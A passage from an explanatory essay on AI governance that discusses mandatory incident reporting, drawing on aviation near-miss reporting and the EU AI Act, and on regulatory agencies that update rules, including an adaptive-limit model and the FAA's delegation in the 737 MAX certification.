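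### Incident reporting

If governments can't predict which harms will appear, they can require companies to report them. Aviation has the best-known example. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such near misses for the FAA, and people who filed them received limited protection from penalties.

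Other industries have had less success with mandatory reporting. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that few people report bad reactions to vaccines even when required to. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but four years later officials had not decided which incidents count, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

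AI rules have the same weakness. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the scope of this duty depends on one definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 27 reporting provisions and found that some borrow their triggers from older laws. Under those provisions, a severe AI incident may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. South Korea's guidance for financial firms avoids part of this problem by requiring a report when there is concern that an incident may occur.

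When a danger is too severe to learn about from a disaster, the most valuable reports are those of near misses. Near misses are also the easiest to hide, so protecting those who report them from penalties probably matters more for getting them reported than a large fine.

### Agencies that update the rules

A legislature can set a goal and let an agency revise the details. Building codes work this way in many places, and officials have repeatedly changed them as engineers learned more about fires and earthquakes. Winter and Bullock want AI definitions that officials can update more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute.

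Koh and Sanguanmoo make a theoretical case for a version of this. In their model, a regulator limits how much a developer can expand a technology in each period and changes the limit as evidence arrives. The developer may know more than the regulator but cares too little about harm to others. If it chooses to go slower than the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, so the regulator can safely let it. This adaptive limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer learns. But the model has one developer and no foreign rival, and the regulator must be able to monitor and enforce the limit. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo found that an adjustable limit is best when the regulator also learns, which makes its expertise important.

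Regulatory agencies are often slow. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard, and 19 years in one case. Agencies can also depend too much on the companies they oversee. The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. American commercial flying is still extremely safe, so the crashes are a reason to watch how an agency delegates its work rather than a reason to have no agency.

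An AI agency would have to work much faster than either. The Institute for Security and Technology studied a proposal that would require government tests before release but let a developer go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. An understaffed agency would then let models through by running out of time.
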